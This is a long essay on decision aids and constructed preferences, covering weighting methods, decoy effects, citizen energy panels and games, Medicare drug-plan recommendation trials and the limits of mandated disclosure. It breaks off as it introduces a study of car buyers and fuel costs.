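The same thing happens with public safety. Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic asked one group to choose between two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life, and 67% chose that one. A second group saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. Both groups considered lives and money, but the group that chose directly gave lives far more weight.

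People may still have some values. Fischhoff's 1991 article *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* contrasts the extreme view that people can give a considered answer to almost any question about what they want with the opposite extreme, that they hold firm views on a few basic matters and must work out the rest when asked. If the second view is nearer the truth, a patient may know that she dreads disability and dislikes pain without knowing how many cases of muscle pain she would accept to prevent one stroke. Slovic quotes advice that he and two colleagues gave to designers of surveys on the value of the environment, telling them to act as architects of people's preferences rather than archaeologists.

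### Three insurance plans

Suppose three health insurance plans cover the same care from the same doctors and differ only in cost. The buyer always pays the premium, and in a year of serious illness or injury also pays medical bills up to a limit.

| Plan | Premium | Limit on bills | Total in a good year | Total in a bad year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,200 | 3,000 | 1,200 | 4,200 |
| B | 2,400 | 500 | 2,400 | 2,900 |
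| C | 2,600 | 700 | 2,600 | 3,300 |

Plan C costs 200 more than B in a good year and 400 more in a bad one. It is a dominated option, which means it is no better than some other option in any respect and worse in at least one. A tool can remove it whatever the buyer's values, as long as the table covers everything that matters. If C were the only plan that included the buyer's doctor, the tool would have to keep it.

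The choice between A and B depends on the chance of a bad year, *p*. The average costs are equal when

1,200 + 3,000*p* = 2,400 + 500*p*

which gives *p* = 1,200/2,500, or 48%. Below that chance A is cheaper on average, and above it B is.

A cautious buyer may still choose B when a bad year is less likely than that. If the chance is 40%, A costs 2,400 on average and B costs 2,600, but the worst possible total is 4,200 with A and 2,900 with B. Someone who would have to borrow to pay 4,200 could reasonably think the extra 200 worth paying, while a buyer with plenty of savings could reasonably take A. The tool should show the whole range because a single average for each plan would hide this trade-off.

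Real years fall between the two extremes. If the buyer pays every bill up to the limit, A is cheaper in any year with bills below 1,700, and B is cheaper above that. Many people will find it easier to guess whether their bills will pass 1,700 than to estimate a probability. Some insurance websites go further and recommend a plan, but the decision analysts argue for leaving A and B side by side and letting the buyer decide how much the protection is worth.

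### Turning values into weights

Most choices involve things that have no common unit. The standard method, which Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in a 1976 textbook, scores each option on each consideration and adds up the scores after multiplying each by a weight:

*V* = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

Here *V* is the option's overall value, each *v* is its score on one consideration, and each *w* is the weight given to that consideration. Scores run from 0 for the worst option available to 100 for the best, and the weights add up to 1.

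Suppose the stroke patient could also take a stronger tablet, which prevents more strokes but causes more muscle pain. Over ten years, with scores that rise in a straight line between the worst and best figures, the options compare like this:

| Option | Strokes per 100 people | Muscle pain per 100 people | Value if strokes get 25% of the weight | Value at 50% | Value at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
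| No tablet | 4 | 2 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| Ordinary tablet | 3 | 5 | 65 | 60 | 55 |
| Stronger tablet | 2 | 12 | 25 | 50 | 75 |

Each option comes out best for some patients, depending on how much of the weight they give to strokes. Taking no tablet is best below 37.5%, the ordinary tablet is best from there to about 58%, and the stronger tablet is best above that. A patient who gives strokes around 80% does not need to be precise, but one near 58% has a close decision between the two tablets.

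Keeney has long warned against setting weights by asking people how important each consideration is, because importance means little without knowing how much the options differ. The Ottawa guide takes much this approach with its ratings from 0 to 5. Almost everyone will say that strokes matter more than muscle pain, but if the stronger tablet lowered the number of strokes only from 4 in 100 to 3.9, strokes should have very little influence on the choice.

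Swing weighting deals with this by asking about the actual differences between the options. The patient imagines an option that combines the worst outcomes available, 4 strokes and 12 cases of muscle pain per 100 people, and says whether she would first reduce strokes from 4 to 2 or muscle pain from 12 to 2. The change she picks gets 100 points. If she picks strokes and thinks the improvement in muscle pain is worth a third as much, that improvement gets about 33 points. Dividing each score by the total gives weights of 75% for strokes and 25% for muscle pain.

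Even swaps, a method that Keeney and Raiffa developed with John Hammond, avoids weights. The user says how much of one thing would exactly make up for a change in another. For every 100 people, a patient might accept up to 4 extra cases of muscle pain to reduce strokes from 4 to 3. The ordinary tablet causes only 3 extra cases, so she should take it. The road-safety researchers asked this kind of question when they left a figure blank, and people's answers can contradict what they choose directly.

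The Pareto frontier is the set of options that no other option dominates. All three options in the table are on it. A tool that shows only the highest-scoring option can hide some of them. If the ordinary tablet caused muscle pain in 8 people per 100 instead of 5, it would remain on the frontier, but no set of weights would put it first. A patient who wanted to avoid both extremes might still prefer it.

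A weighted sum also lets a high score on one consideration make up for a low score on any other. This does not suit someone who would refuse any option that might keep her from working. The psychologist David Krantz, whom Slovic quotes, doubts that there is always something to maximise. He thinks people have many goals that cannot be measured on one scale, and that they should treat a decision as a problem to solve.

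### Inferring weights from choices

Some tools estimate the weights from a series of hypothetical choices. In a choice experiment, a patient might choose between an injection that relieves pain in 70 people out of 100 and a pill that relieves it in 50. She then compares other pairs with different levels of relief, side effects and cost. A statistical model estimates how much each feature influenced her answers and predicts which real treatment she would prefer. Patients may find this easier than assigning points, because each question resembles the decision they have to make.

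*Embedding a Choice Experiment in an Online Decision Aid or Tool* (Wickramasekera, Shackley and Rowen, 2025) found 22 health tools that used this method, 17 of them American. They covered conditions such as knee arthritis, prostate cancer and ulcerative colitis. Each tool included 3 to 15 features, most often how well a treatment works (20 tools) and its side effects (15 tools), while seven tools included cost.

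Ten of the tools used adaptive conjoint analysis, in which the computer chooses later questions based on earlier answers. Patients usually answered 6 to 12 questions with this design, and 16 to 20 with ordinary conjoint analysis. That is not much information for estimating a dozen weights. The reviewers found four experimental ways of linking a patient's answers to real treatments. One of them uses types of preference that researchers have already identified. If a tool assigns a patient to one of these types, part of the result comes from other people's values.

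Sixteen tools showed patients how much each feature had mattered in their answers, and five ranked the treatments by how well they matched. The evaluations had 23 to 743 participants and used more than 40 different outcomes. Researchers used the most common one, the Decisional Conflict Scale, for only six tools. The outcomes overlap too little to show which design works best. Wickramasekera and colleagues set out to map the methods rather than measure their effects, and conclude that the field has no established best practice.

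### Charts, filters and decoys

A small table can compare three plans, but a buyer may face forty. *Exploring Visualization Support for Early-Career Decision Making* (Oral, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design for larger sets. Each row is an option and each column is a consideration. Coloured bars show how much each consideration adds to an option's total, and the ranking updates as the user moves sliders to change the weights. Some tools also remove dominated options or let the user filter the list.

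Filters are quick but crude. A buyer who hides every insurance plan that could cost more than 4,000 will never see A or learn that it saves 1,200 in a good year. A slider keeps A on the screen and only moves it down the list.

Oral and colleagues studied people making such decisions for the first time. Student borrowers focused on whether they could afford the monthly repayments, job seekers applied yes-or-no filters, and both groups tended to neglect long-term consequences. When given comparison tables with sorting, filtering and scoring, participants compared options more systematically and noticed considerations they had missed. The studies were small and exploratory, so they do not show whether participants made better decisions.

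The type of chart may matter less than designers think. In 2018 Evanthia Dimara, Anastasia Bezerianos and Pierre Dragicevic had people choose holiday packages using one of three displays: a table with graphical bars, a grid of scatterplots, or parallel coordinates, in which each option is a line crossing one axis per consideration. They measured accuracy by how well people's choices matched their stated priorities. The three displays did about equally well on most measures, but people decided faster with the table.

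In *Human Interpretation of Trade-Off Diagrams in Multi-Objective Problems*, Oprean, Spence and colleagues tested whether letting users move the controls helps them. The 142 participants decided how much waste a factory should discharge into a lake, which brought in money but harmed the water. Some moved sliders and watched a diagram respond, while others saw six still examples. Half the conditions also replaced words such as "water quality" with letters. The researchers scored each decision by how close it came to the Pareto frontier, compared with random decisions. They found that interactivity and real-world labels each affected how well people could use the diagrams.

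Leaving a bad option on the screen can also distort a choice. Plan C is worse than B in every year, but it costs 900 less than A in a bad year. It therefore makes B look good without doing the same for A. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto showed in 1982 that adding such a decoy draws people towards the option that dominates it. A seller could add C to sell more of B, without expecting anyone to buy C.

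Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found in 2014 that the effect appeared mainly when people compared numbers, and largely vanished when they saw pictures of the products or tried them. But decision tools mostly present numbers. Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic also found the effect in scatterplots, including ones with many options. In later experiments, Dimara and other colleagues found that highlighting the undominated options weakened it, and that letting people remove dominated ones reduced it much more. These results are a good reason to take C off the screen, and explain why in a note, before the buyer compares A and B.

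### Choosing a country's electricity

People need a tool like this even more for public decisions, since few citizens have ever had to compare a gas plant with a dam. Researchers in Switzerland have tested several. In one, an online tool called Riskmeter, users move sliders to put together the country's electricity supply for 2035. The mix must meet a demand of 70 terawatt-hours a year, and each of the 13 options, from hydropower to saving electricity, has a realistic upper limit.

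In *Perspectives of informed citizen panel on low-carbon electricity portfolios in Switzerland*, Volken, Xexakis and Trutnevyte (2018) informed 46 people in Zurich through factsheets, Riskmeter and group discussions. The participants learned a lot and strongly supported low-carbon electricity, but four weeks later they tended to return to their original opinions.

*Informed Citizen Panels* repeated the procedure in Geneva with a different result. For *Informed Citizen Panels on the Swiss Electricity Mix 2035* (2019), 33 people spent over an hour reading the factsheets and then attended a workshop of two and a half hours. They rated their support for each technology from 1 to 7 at three points. The clearest changes were these:

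| Technology | Before | After factsheets and discussion | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep geothermal | 5.5 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Waste incineration | 4.6 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| Woody biomass | 5.1 | 3.8 | 4.7 |

Two of these three changes lasted. Support for biogas and natural gas also fell and stayed lower. Opinions of solar, wind and nuclear power hardly moved, which fits Fischhoff's view that people have firm preferences on some matters and have to construct them on others. Support for geothermal power fell partly because participants corrected a misunderstanding. Geneva has a popular programme that uses shallow underground heat for buildings, and participants learned from the factsheets that deep plants for electricity cost more and carry a risk of earthquakes.

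Support for deep geothermal power and biogas stayed down in Zurich too, which makes the contrast between the cities less sharp. Participants in Geneva rated the workshop's influence on them at 6.0 out of 7, compared with 3.6 in Zurich. Both panels were small groups of volunteers, and neither study compared them with people who received no information.

Riskmeter probably caused little of the change in Geneva. The researchers took the second set of ratings before anyone had used the tool, so the factsheets and the first discussion must have produced most of the shift. Discussing the electricity mixes after participants had built them made no significant difference.

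Xexakis and Trutnevyte (2019), in *Are interactive web-tools for environmental scenario visualization worth the effort?*, tested an adapted version of the tool more rigorously. They randomly assigned 313 people to use the sliders or to read four ready-made scenarios with short descriptions. The slider group averaged 3.54 correct answers on a seven-question quiz, and the scenario group averaged 4.03. The two groups reported similar understanding, trust and engagement, and spent about the same time on the website.

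The quiz may have been harder with sliders. To check a statement about air pollution "in any scenario", people with sliders had to build test cases, while the other group could look at four pictures. The quiz was a fair test of how well people find facts, but not a good test of how well they form a preference, which the experiment did not measure. Interactive tools can do better when the user needs a calculation. Xexakis and Trutnevyte cite a study in which people with an online tool were better at finding the household appliance with the lowest lifetime cost than people who had seen educational slides.

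People can also use such a tool without changing their minds. In *Affect or information?*, Jobin, Visschers and colleagues asked 100 people to build an electricity supply from eight sources, recorded which facts they opened, and analysed the results for 85 of them. Age, sex, education and political views together explained 12% of the variation in how much renewable energy people chose. Adding their earlier feelings about the technologies raised this to 30%, and then adding the attention they paid to the facts raised it only to 31%.

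These figures are correlations, so they cannot show that the facts had no effect. Two people who read about the cost of wind power might draw opposite conclusions, which a count of page views would not reveal. The researchers also did not measure preferences before people used the tool. Still, the result suggests that users may arrive with their minds made up and use the sliders to record what they already think.

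A game is one way to hold people's attention for longer. *Ensured Energy* (Simpson, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes an online game in which the player runs the Swiss energy system until 2050. Over ten turns, players build power plants, import energy and propose policies that the public may reject, while coping with shocks such as a cold spell. They can't move on until they have enough energy for both summer and winter. The screen shows the effects on money, land and emissions, and no choice is best on all three.

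The researchers put the game into a national survey and randomly assigned 2,025 people either to play it midway through the survey or to receive an invitation to it at the end. Many of those assigned to play never started the game or quit in the first round. People who completed at least seven turns had a median age of 40, compared with 51 for the rest, and were somewhat more worried about the climate. Simpson and colleagues conclude that the game probably did not reach the people who would have gained most from it.

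*When citizens and researchers learn from a serious game* (Brückmann, El-Ajou and Stadelmann-Steffen, 2026) is a later report on a Swiss survey experiment with an energy game. Playing the game had no significant general effect on support for energy policies or on people's belief that they could make a difference, but it did change support for particular energy sources in the direction the game's results suggested. Players may have learned something true about those sources, but the result also means that the designers' assumptions about costs and output can shape players' preferences.

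Governments can use these methods to gather advice without expecting to change anyone's mind. In a participatory value evaluation, which usually takes 20 to 30 minutes, citizens see a government's options, the effects of each and the limits on what the government can do, then recommend a choice and explain it in writing. Mouter, Shortall and colleagues (2021), in *Including young people, cutting time and producing useful outcomes*, tried it with the city of Utrecht, which was planning how to heat homes without natural gas. The evaluation brought in people who seldom take part, especially the young, and gave officials useful results without taking much of their time. It only partly succeeded in raising awareness and in making participation meaningful to citizens.

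### Do the exercises create the preferences?

If people form their preferences during an exercise, whoever designs it influences the result. The philosopher Douglas MacLean raised this problem for medicine in a 1991 paper that Slovic discusses. Doctors who share decisions with patients usually justify it by saying they supply the facts and the patient supplies the preferences. MacLean argued that this justification fails if the preferences form during the conversation. The doctor is then helping to form them, and has to do so consciously and without dominating the patient.

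Small details of an exercise can have this effect. Martin Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt found in 1988 that people give a consideration more total weight when it is split into parts. A tool that listed muscle pain, cramps and weakness separately would probably lead more patients to refuse the stroke tablet than one that listed "muscle problems" once, even though neither list is false.

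Without the exercise, the leaflet's wording would shape patients' preferences instead. The exercise at least records the weights, so the patient can see that strokes got 75% of the weight and lower that figure if she thinks it is too high.

A tool can also ask about the same trade-off in two ways and point out any conflict. Aubert et al. (2023), in *Gamified online surveys*, tested "learning loops", which tell users how consistent their answers are across two methods of measuring preferences. For the stroke patient, the tool might compare her swing weights with the number of extra cases of muscle pain she said she would accept. If both lead to the same tablet, the result does not depend on which of the two methods is used. If they disagree, she needs to think again, and the tool should not use a formula to choose between her answers. Consistent answers do not prove a genuine preference, though,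 because a user may change one just to clear the warning.

Simon et al. (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision, but returned to where they started within a week, and in one experiment within 15 minutes. They suggest that people adjust their preferences to help settle the decision in front of them, without committing themselves for future ones. The lasting changes in Geneva may have been different, because participants had learned facts about cost and earthquakes that were still true four weeks later.

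A preference that fades does little harm if the person can choose again, as with an insurance plan that renews every year. It is more worrying before an operation. When the decision can wait, the tool could repeat the exercise a week later without showing the earlier answers. A patient whose weights change, though she has learned nothing new, has reason to talk the decision over before agreeing to surgery.

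## The case for recommending an option

Few people will compare forty insurance plans. In the United States, people over 65 can buy subsidised drug insurance from private companies through Medicare Part D and can change plans every year. *Why do few Medicare beneficiaries switch their Part D prescription drug plans?* (Hodson and Bruine de Bruin, 2025) reports that only about 10% do. In 2009, only 5.2% of members had the best plan financially, and members overspent by an average of $368 a year.

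The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein think a tool should do more to guide people's choices. They use the term "choice architect" for anyone who designs the setting in which people choose. In *Choice Architecture* (2012), Thaler, Sunstein and Balz want these designers to nudge people towards choices that are better "as judged by themselves", without forcing any outcome on them. They call this libertarian paternalism. In *Paternalism after behavioral economics* (2026), Sunstein distinguishes it from antipaternalism and from the view that people's mistakes justify mandates and bans.

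Those who favour recommending an option start from the fact that people have little attention to spare. They also argue that no display is neutral, as do the psychologist Eric Johnson and others in *Beyond nudges*. Some plan has to come first on the list, and there has to be some outcome for people who don't choose. An alphabetical list favours companies whose names begin with A. If the order will influence people anyway, the designer may as well put a plan that probably suits them at the top.

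### From arithmetic to advice

The mildest help is to work out what each option would cost this particular user. Johnson, Hassin and colleagues (2013), in *Can Consumers Make Affordable Care Affordable?*, asked people to imagine buying health insurance for a family of three. They told them how many times the family would see a doctor and how much its other medical bills would be. The yearly cost of a plan was then

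12 × monthly premium + visits × fee per visit + the deductible or the other bills, whichever is smaller

The deductible is the amount a family must pay before the insurer starts paying. Suppose a family makes nine visits in a year and has $900 of other bills. A plan at $430 a month, with a $15 fee per visit and a $250 deductible, costs 5,160 + 135 + 250 = $5,545. A plan at $370 a month, with a $25 fee per visit and a $750 deductible, costs 4,440 + 225 + 750 = $5,415. The second plan is cheaper even though its deductible is three times as high. Participants tended to give deductibles too much weight.

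Everyone in the analysis had passed a test on the insurance terms, but they found the cheapest of four plans only 42% of the time and the cheapest of eight 21% of the time, which was not statistically different from guessing. Paying them for right answers did not help. They were also fairly confident, and their confidence was almost unrelated to whether they were right.

A calculator that showed each plan's total yearly cost had no clear effect alone in one experiment, and in another people still chose correctly only 47% of the time. It worked better when the researchers also taught people how the costs add up and what the calculator did.

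Ranking goes further by sorting the plans by total cost. With the three insurance plans from the earlier example, a buyer who expects bills of 600 would see A first at 1,800, then B at 2,900 and C at 3,200. A buyer who expects bills of 2,500 would see B first at 2,900, then C at 3,300 and A at 3,700.

A shortlist shows the top few options and leaves the rest for a later screen. In *Choice Architecture for Healthier Insurance Decisions*, Dellaert, Johnson and colleagues (2024) found that ranking and shortlisting together focus people's attention on better plans, though neither always helps by itself. An earlier version, *Choice Architecture for Healthier Insurance Choices* (2019), estimated that the reduction in mistakes was worth hundreds of dollars a year. These benefits depend on how well the designer can predict what suits each user. If the best plans are not near the top, a shortlist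 discourages people from looking for them.

A default is what people get if they do nothing. *Social Care Insurance*, a review of the psychology of buying insurance, describes an American study of workplace pensions. When the employer enrolled new staff automatically, 86% were in the scheme a year later, compared with 49% when they had to sign up. Sceptics doubt that most nudges have effects nearly that large.

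A smart default differs from one user to the next. Johnson and colleagues preselected the cheapest plan for each person's expected use of medical care, and people chose better. When people also had a calculator, they did about as well as a group of MBA students, who had chosen correctly 73% of the time. The researchers point out that 21% of people rejected the default, so not everyone was accepting it mindlessly. But the default was always the right answer, so those people were wrong to reject it, and the experiment could not show how many would have noticed a bad default.

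A tool can also tell the user which option to take. In *Can Plan Recommendations Improve the Coverage Decisions of Vulnerable Populations*, an experiment with imaginary plans and real payments, fewer than half of the participants chose the best plan unaided. A recommendation raised the share by 21 percentage points. Recommendations from a physician and from the government worked about equally well, while a third kind had no clear effect. *An evaluation of strategies commonly used by health advocate programs* compared ways of guiding patients to cheaper medical providers. A recommendation worked better than testimonials or waiving the patient's fee, but it had less effect on mistrustful people.

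### A letter to patients in Wisconsin

Those experiments used imaginary purchases, but *Comparison Friction* (Kling, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2011) studied people choosing their own drug insurance for 2007. The researchers recruited patients aged 65 and over from the University of Wisconsin's hospitals and asked them by phone which medicines they took. The 406 people in the main analysis were 75 years old on average, took five or six medicines, and had 54 plans to choose from. About half had a college degree.

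The researchers entered each person's medicines into Medicare's website. They then sent 209 of the 406 a one-page letter that listed:

- the person's current plan and its estimated cost for 2007
- the cheapest plan for that person and its estimated cost
- how much the person could save by switching to it

The letter also reminded people that they could change plans until 31 December, and came with a printout of the costs of every plan. The other 197 people got a letter with the website's address. Both groups received a booklet on how to use the site.

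In the group that got a letter with personal figures, 28% switched plans, compared with 17% of the others. The group's predicted costs for the year fell by an average of about $100 more, or roughly 5%. That average includes the majority who kept their plans.

Anyone could have got these figures free. When a research assistant phoned Medicare posing as a member's relative, staff consistently looked up the medicines and identified a low-cost plan. Yet in a national survey, only 18% of members had ever looked at a personalised comparison. Kling and colleagues think people did not look because they expected to save little. Among people in the comparison group who could guess how much the cheapest plan would save them, more than 70% guessed too low.

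Moving everyone to their cheapest plan would have saved them about $527 each, roughly five times the savings from the letter. Only 9% of recipients switched to the plan the letter named, versus 2% of the comparison group, while 20% switched to some other plan, versus 15%. Many recipients seem to have responded to the letter by shopping around rather than by following its recommendation.

The savings were also forecasts, based on the medicines people took in 2006. Among people the researchers reached again in 2008, actual costs were $137 lower in the letter group, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. For one person in ten, the chosen plan cost at least $1,872 more than predicted. If a tool shows only a single figure for each plan, users can't see that the figure may be wrong by much more than the average saving.

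### Adding an expert's score

The Wisconsin letter both gave people information and pointed them to one plan. In *How do Humans Interact with Algorithms?*, Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale (2019) separated the two. They invited 29,451 patients of a large medical group in northern California to join a trial during the enrolment period for 2017. Of these, 1,185 joined and 928 answered the final survey.

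The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. The first got the usual information: a reminder of the deadline and links to Medicare's website and advisers. The second could use an online tool that imported their prescriptions and listed every plan with its estimated total cost for them and Medicare's quality rating of up to five stars. The third could use the same tool, but it also showed an expert score out of 100 for each plan and labeled the three highest-scoring plans as recommended.

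The score combined only the cost and the star rating, which were already on the screen. Both versions of the tool listed the plans in order of score, but only one displayed the score. The trial therefore tested the effect of adding visible scores and labels to a ranked list, not the effect of ranking itself.

| Outcome | Usual information | Effect of personal information | Effect of personal information with expert scores |
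|---|---|---|---|
| Switched plans | 28% | 1 point higher | 8 points higher |
| Average fall in expected cost | $112 | About $50 more | $94 more |
| Very satisfied with the process | 39% | 6 points higher | 8 points higher |
| Chose one of the three top-scoring plans | 39% | 5 to 6 points higher | 5 to 6 points higher |

Personal information alone had no statistically significant effects. The effects on switching and cost were clearer when the tool also showed expert scores, though the difference in switching between the two versions was significant only at the 10% level. These figures include the fifth of people who never logged in. Among those who used the version with scores, switching rose by 10 percentage points and savings by $116.

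The savings are probably yearly, since spending in the top-scoring plans averaged only $843. *Can machine-based advice help you make better financial decisions?*, a summary two of the researchers wrote for the Stanford policy institute SIEPR, gives the savings as $71 a month, which is hard to reconcile with that average.

Advice did not save people time. In the group with the usual information, 75% spent more than an hour on the choice, and adding scores raised this by 8 percentage points. People with scores also clicked around the tool more. Bundorf and colleagues conclude that advice encourages people to think about a choice rather than replacing their thinking. Advice had no detectable effect on decisional conflict.

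Oddly, the scores increased switching, but people who saw them were not much more likely to choose a top-scoring plan than people who saw only the ranked list. The trial may have been too small to detect a difference. Many people were also already in a top-scoring plan, which left less room for improvement.

### New facts or new weights?

Bundorf and colleagues also wanted to know what the advice had changed in people's minds. They modelled the value of a plan to a buyer as a weighted sum, much like the one decision analysts use:

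*V* = −*a* × cost + *b* × stars + an amount for each well-known brand

The ratio *b*/*a* is how many dollars the buyer would pay for an extra star. A buyer can choose badly by being wrong about a plan's cost or stars, or by being unsure how much a star should matter. Bundorf and colleagues call it "learning" when advice corrects beliefs about the plan, and "interpretation" when it changes the weights *a* and *b*.

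Both groups with the tool saw the same costs and stars, and the scores added no facts, so the researchers attribute any difference in how these groups valued cost and stars to interpretation. People who saw only the facts chose as if an extra star were worth $740, compared with $483 for people who also saw the scores. *How Do Consumers Interact with Digital Expert Advice?* (2024), the published version of the study, puts the drop in value at 37% for a star and 14% for the most popular brand.

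Suppose one plan costs $600 more than another and has one more star. On these estimates, a typical user who sees only the facts about both plans would choose the one with the extra star, while a typical user who sees the same facts and the scores would choose the cheaper one.

This matters for autonomy. Advice that only corrects people's facts leads them to the plan they would have chosen had they been better informed, but advice that changes how much weight they give each feature may lead them to the plan somebody else would have chosen for them. In this trial, the weights came from an outside company's scoring formula, which ignored how much each user cared about quality.

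Slovic's work on constructed preferences makes this less alarming. Few people have a firm idea of how much one star on a government rating is worth to them, and $740 may be too high because the stars were prominent on the screen. But a buyer with no firm idea is also easy to influence, so the choice of formula matters more.

Another possible explanation for the result is that users did not realise the score merely combined two numbers they could already see. If some thought the expert had also checked how well each insurer treats its customers, the score would have changed their beliefs about the plans, not their weights. Others may have looked only at the three labelled plans. Either would change people's choices and could wrongly appear in the model as a change in values.

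### Whose interests, whose values?

An adviser may have something to sell. Kling and colleagues warn that insurers could capture the market for advice. The people in Johnson's experiments could not tell their good choices from their bad ones, so they would be unlikely to notice if a list were sorted by commission. In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2025) supports "choice engines", AI tools that help people choose products, but accepts that self-interested firms could use them to exploit customers' ignorance and biases.

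Companies can exploit a formula even when its designers are honest. Medicare's website assumed that people would take their current medicines all year. Kling and colleagues note that an insurer could therefore look cheap by cutting its prices for medicines people take briefly and raising them for those they take long-term.

The usual reply is to regulate the adviser. A public body could run the tool, or the law could ban commissions and require firms to publish their formulas. SIEPR stresses that users must be able to judge the criteria behind a recommendation. Supporters can add that sellers already nudge people through advertising and decoys like plan C, and removing honest advice would not stop them.

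A single ranking also cannot suit everyone. In the California trial, two people with the same prescriptions saw the plans in the same order, even if one cared far more about customer service. Bundorf and colleagues used the weights they had estimated for each of the three groups to simulate the choices of everyone they had invited. All three sets of weights and the expert's formula put the same plan first for only 24% of people. The researchers could not say which choice was right for the rest, because they did not know what those people would want on reflection.

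Sunstein's answer is to fit the advice to the person. The Regulatory Review's *Harnessing AI to Combat Climate Change* describes his example of a car recommendation tool that would offer an efficient petrol model to a buyer who does not want an electric one. The tool's designers still need a way to learn what each buyer wants. They can question buyers, which brings back the exercises that decision analysts use, or base recommendations on what similar buyers chose. Bundorf and colleagues warn that the second method would also reproduce those buyers' mistakes.

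Recommendations are easiest to defend when the choice hardly depends on the user's values, as when a tool warns buyers off an option that is worse than another in some way and better in none. Deciding whether to take the stroke tablet is the kind of choice where they are hardest to defend, because a website that preselected "take the tablet" would be deciding for patients how much muscle pain they should accept to avoid a stroke.

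### The people who stay away

Only 4% of the people invited to the California trial enrolled. They were healthier than the rest, more often white, and lived in richer areas. Of those who enrolled, 96% had used their medical records online, compared with 69% of everyone invited. Even among enrollees who got only the usual information, 28% switched plans, nearly three times the national rate.

Bundorf and colleagues then used a machine-learning method to estimate how the tool's effect varied with age, health, use of online records and other characteristics. They applied the results to everyone they had invited. The tool would apparently have had more effect on the people who did not take part, increasing switching by 3 to 4 points more and producing greater savings. The largest predicted effects were among older people, women, non-white patients and those who seldom used online records. Take-up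 was clearly low, but this prediction is shaky because the trial was too small to confirm that the effect varied between people at all.

One remedy is to send people advice without waiting for them to look for it, as SIEPR recommends and the Wisconsin researchers did. Their letter cut predicted costs by $129 for people without a college degree and by $91 for graduates, so it did not seem to help only the educated. However, Hodson and Bruine de Bruin describe a project in which pharmacy students gave 1,300 free consultations on drug plans, and a third of the people they saw were overpaying but declined help to switch. Some may have distrusted the advice, since in interviews members often said they relied on a pharmacist or adviser they already knew.

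Defaults apply even to people who ignore their mail, but those people are also the least likely to switch out of a bad default. In Medicare's Part D drug program, two-thirds of members who qualify for low-income support are still in the plan they first got by default.

### Telling help from steering

A rise in switching cannot show that a tool helped, because a misleading tool would also make people switch. Kling and colleagues therefore looked at the next enrolment period, when 20% of the letter group switched plans again, compared with 23% of the others, so recipients were not quick to undo their choices. This is weak evidence that the letter helped, since most people stay in whatever plan they have.

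Their blind comparison is more informative. In 2008 they described pairs of unnamed plans by personal cost, size and quality rating, and asked people which they preferred. Among people who had switched plans for 2007, 61% of the comparison group did not pick their new plan over their old one, versus 16% of the letter group. This suggests the letter helped people find plans they preferred even without knowing the name. But only a few dozen people in each group had switched. The descriptions also left out the brand and the insurer's service, so someone who had switched for better service would look mistaken.

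In a stronger test, researchers would ask people what matters to them before showing them any advice. They could then randomly assign people to different reasonable formulas for ranking plans, such as one that favours low cost and one that favours quality. If the tool is helping, people who care most about quality should often reject the top plan on the cost-based list. If they accept whatever comes first on either list, the tool is steering them. The researchers could also explain the formula afterwards, let everyone change their mind, and check a year later what people had paid. The California trial measured expected costs and satisfaction with the process, but not whether people's choices matched priorities they had stated beforehand.

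## The case that information tools change little

Some sceptics think it hardly matters whether a tool offers plain numbers, a gist summary, values exercises or a recommendation, because most people will ignore it and most of the rest will choose as they would have anyway. Others accept that tools have small effects, but think that working on them distracts from changing the rules and prices people face.

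### Disclosures that nobody reads

Mandated disclosure is a legal duty to give people standard information before they decide something. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, the law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) found several hundred such laws in California, Michigan and Illinois alone. Lenders must state their interest rates, surgeons must describe the alternatives to an operation, and dog breeders must tell buyers they can return a sick puppy. Ben-Shahar (2014) writes in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a summary of the pair's later book, that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

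Critics argue that disclosure needs too many things to go right. Lawmakers have to pick the right facts, the business has to supply them, and the customer has to read, understand and use them. If 70% of the people who reached each of five such stages got past it, only 17% would get past all five.

Online contracts fail to inform people because almost no one reads them. One software company hid a promise of $1,000 in its licence agreement for a user who responded. The first response came after four months and 3,000 downloads. In a more systematic study, about one person in a thousand scrolled through the terms before agreeing to them. Those who did spent a median of 29 seconds on pages that averaged more than 2,000 words.

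Loan disclosures fail because borrowers don't understand them. Since 1968, American lenders have had to state the annual percentage rate (APR), which expresses the cost of a loan as a yearly percentage. Most borrowers think the APR applies to the sum they first borrowed, but it applies to what they still owe. On a loan of 1,000 dollars at 12%, repaid in equal monthly instalments over a year, they would expect to pay 120 dollars in interest but would actually pay about 66. Ben-Shahar and Schneider add that the law seems to have made only well-educated and well-off borrowers more aware of credit terms.

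The medical examples are closer to decision aids. In one study, researchers tried to teach patients how health insurers' payments could influence their doctors. They posted the information, phoned to explain it, repeated it and quizzed people on it. Patients learned a good deal, but most still could not answer more than half of the questions. Some American states required doctors by law to tell women with breast cancer about the alternatives to mastectomy. Breast-conserving surgery became 6% to 13% more common, but the increase lasted only three to twelve months.

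Much of this evidence concerns documents unlike a decision aid. A lender's form describes one loan, often in language the lender has no reason to make clear, while a decision aid compares several options and its developers want people to understand it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider criticize the standard set of information that a law requires one party to give another, and do not claim that information never helps. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* objects that even this narrower criticism goes too far, because mandatory disclosure often does seem to work.

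Disclosure can also help people who never read it. A hospital that has to publish its results may improve its care to avoid a bad report, a possibility that Ben-Shahar and Schneider raise themselves. But this does not help a patient choose between two treatments at the same hospital.

### Fuel costs and the cars people bought

A fairer test of information tools gives people clear figures about their own options and then records what they choose. *Are Consumers Poorly Informed about Fuel Economy?* (Allcott and Knittel, 2019) reports two such experiments with American car buyers.

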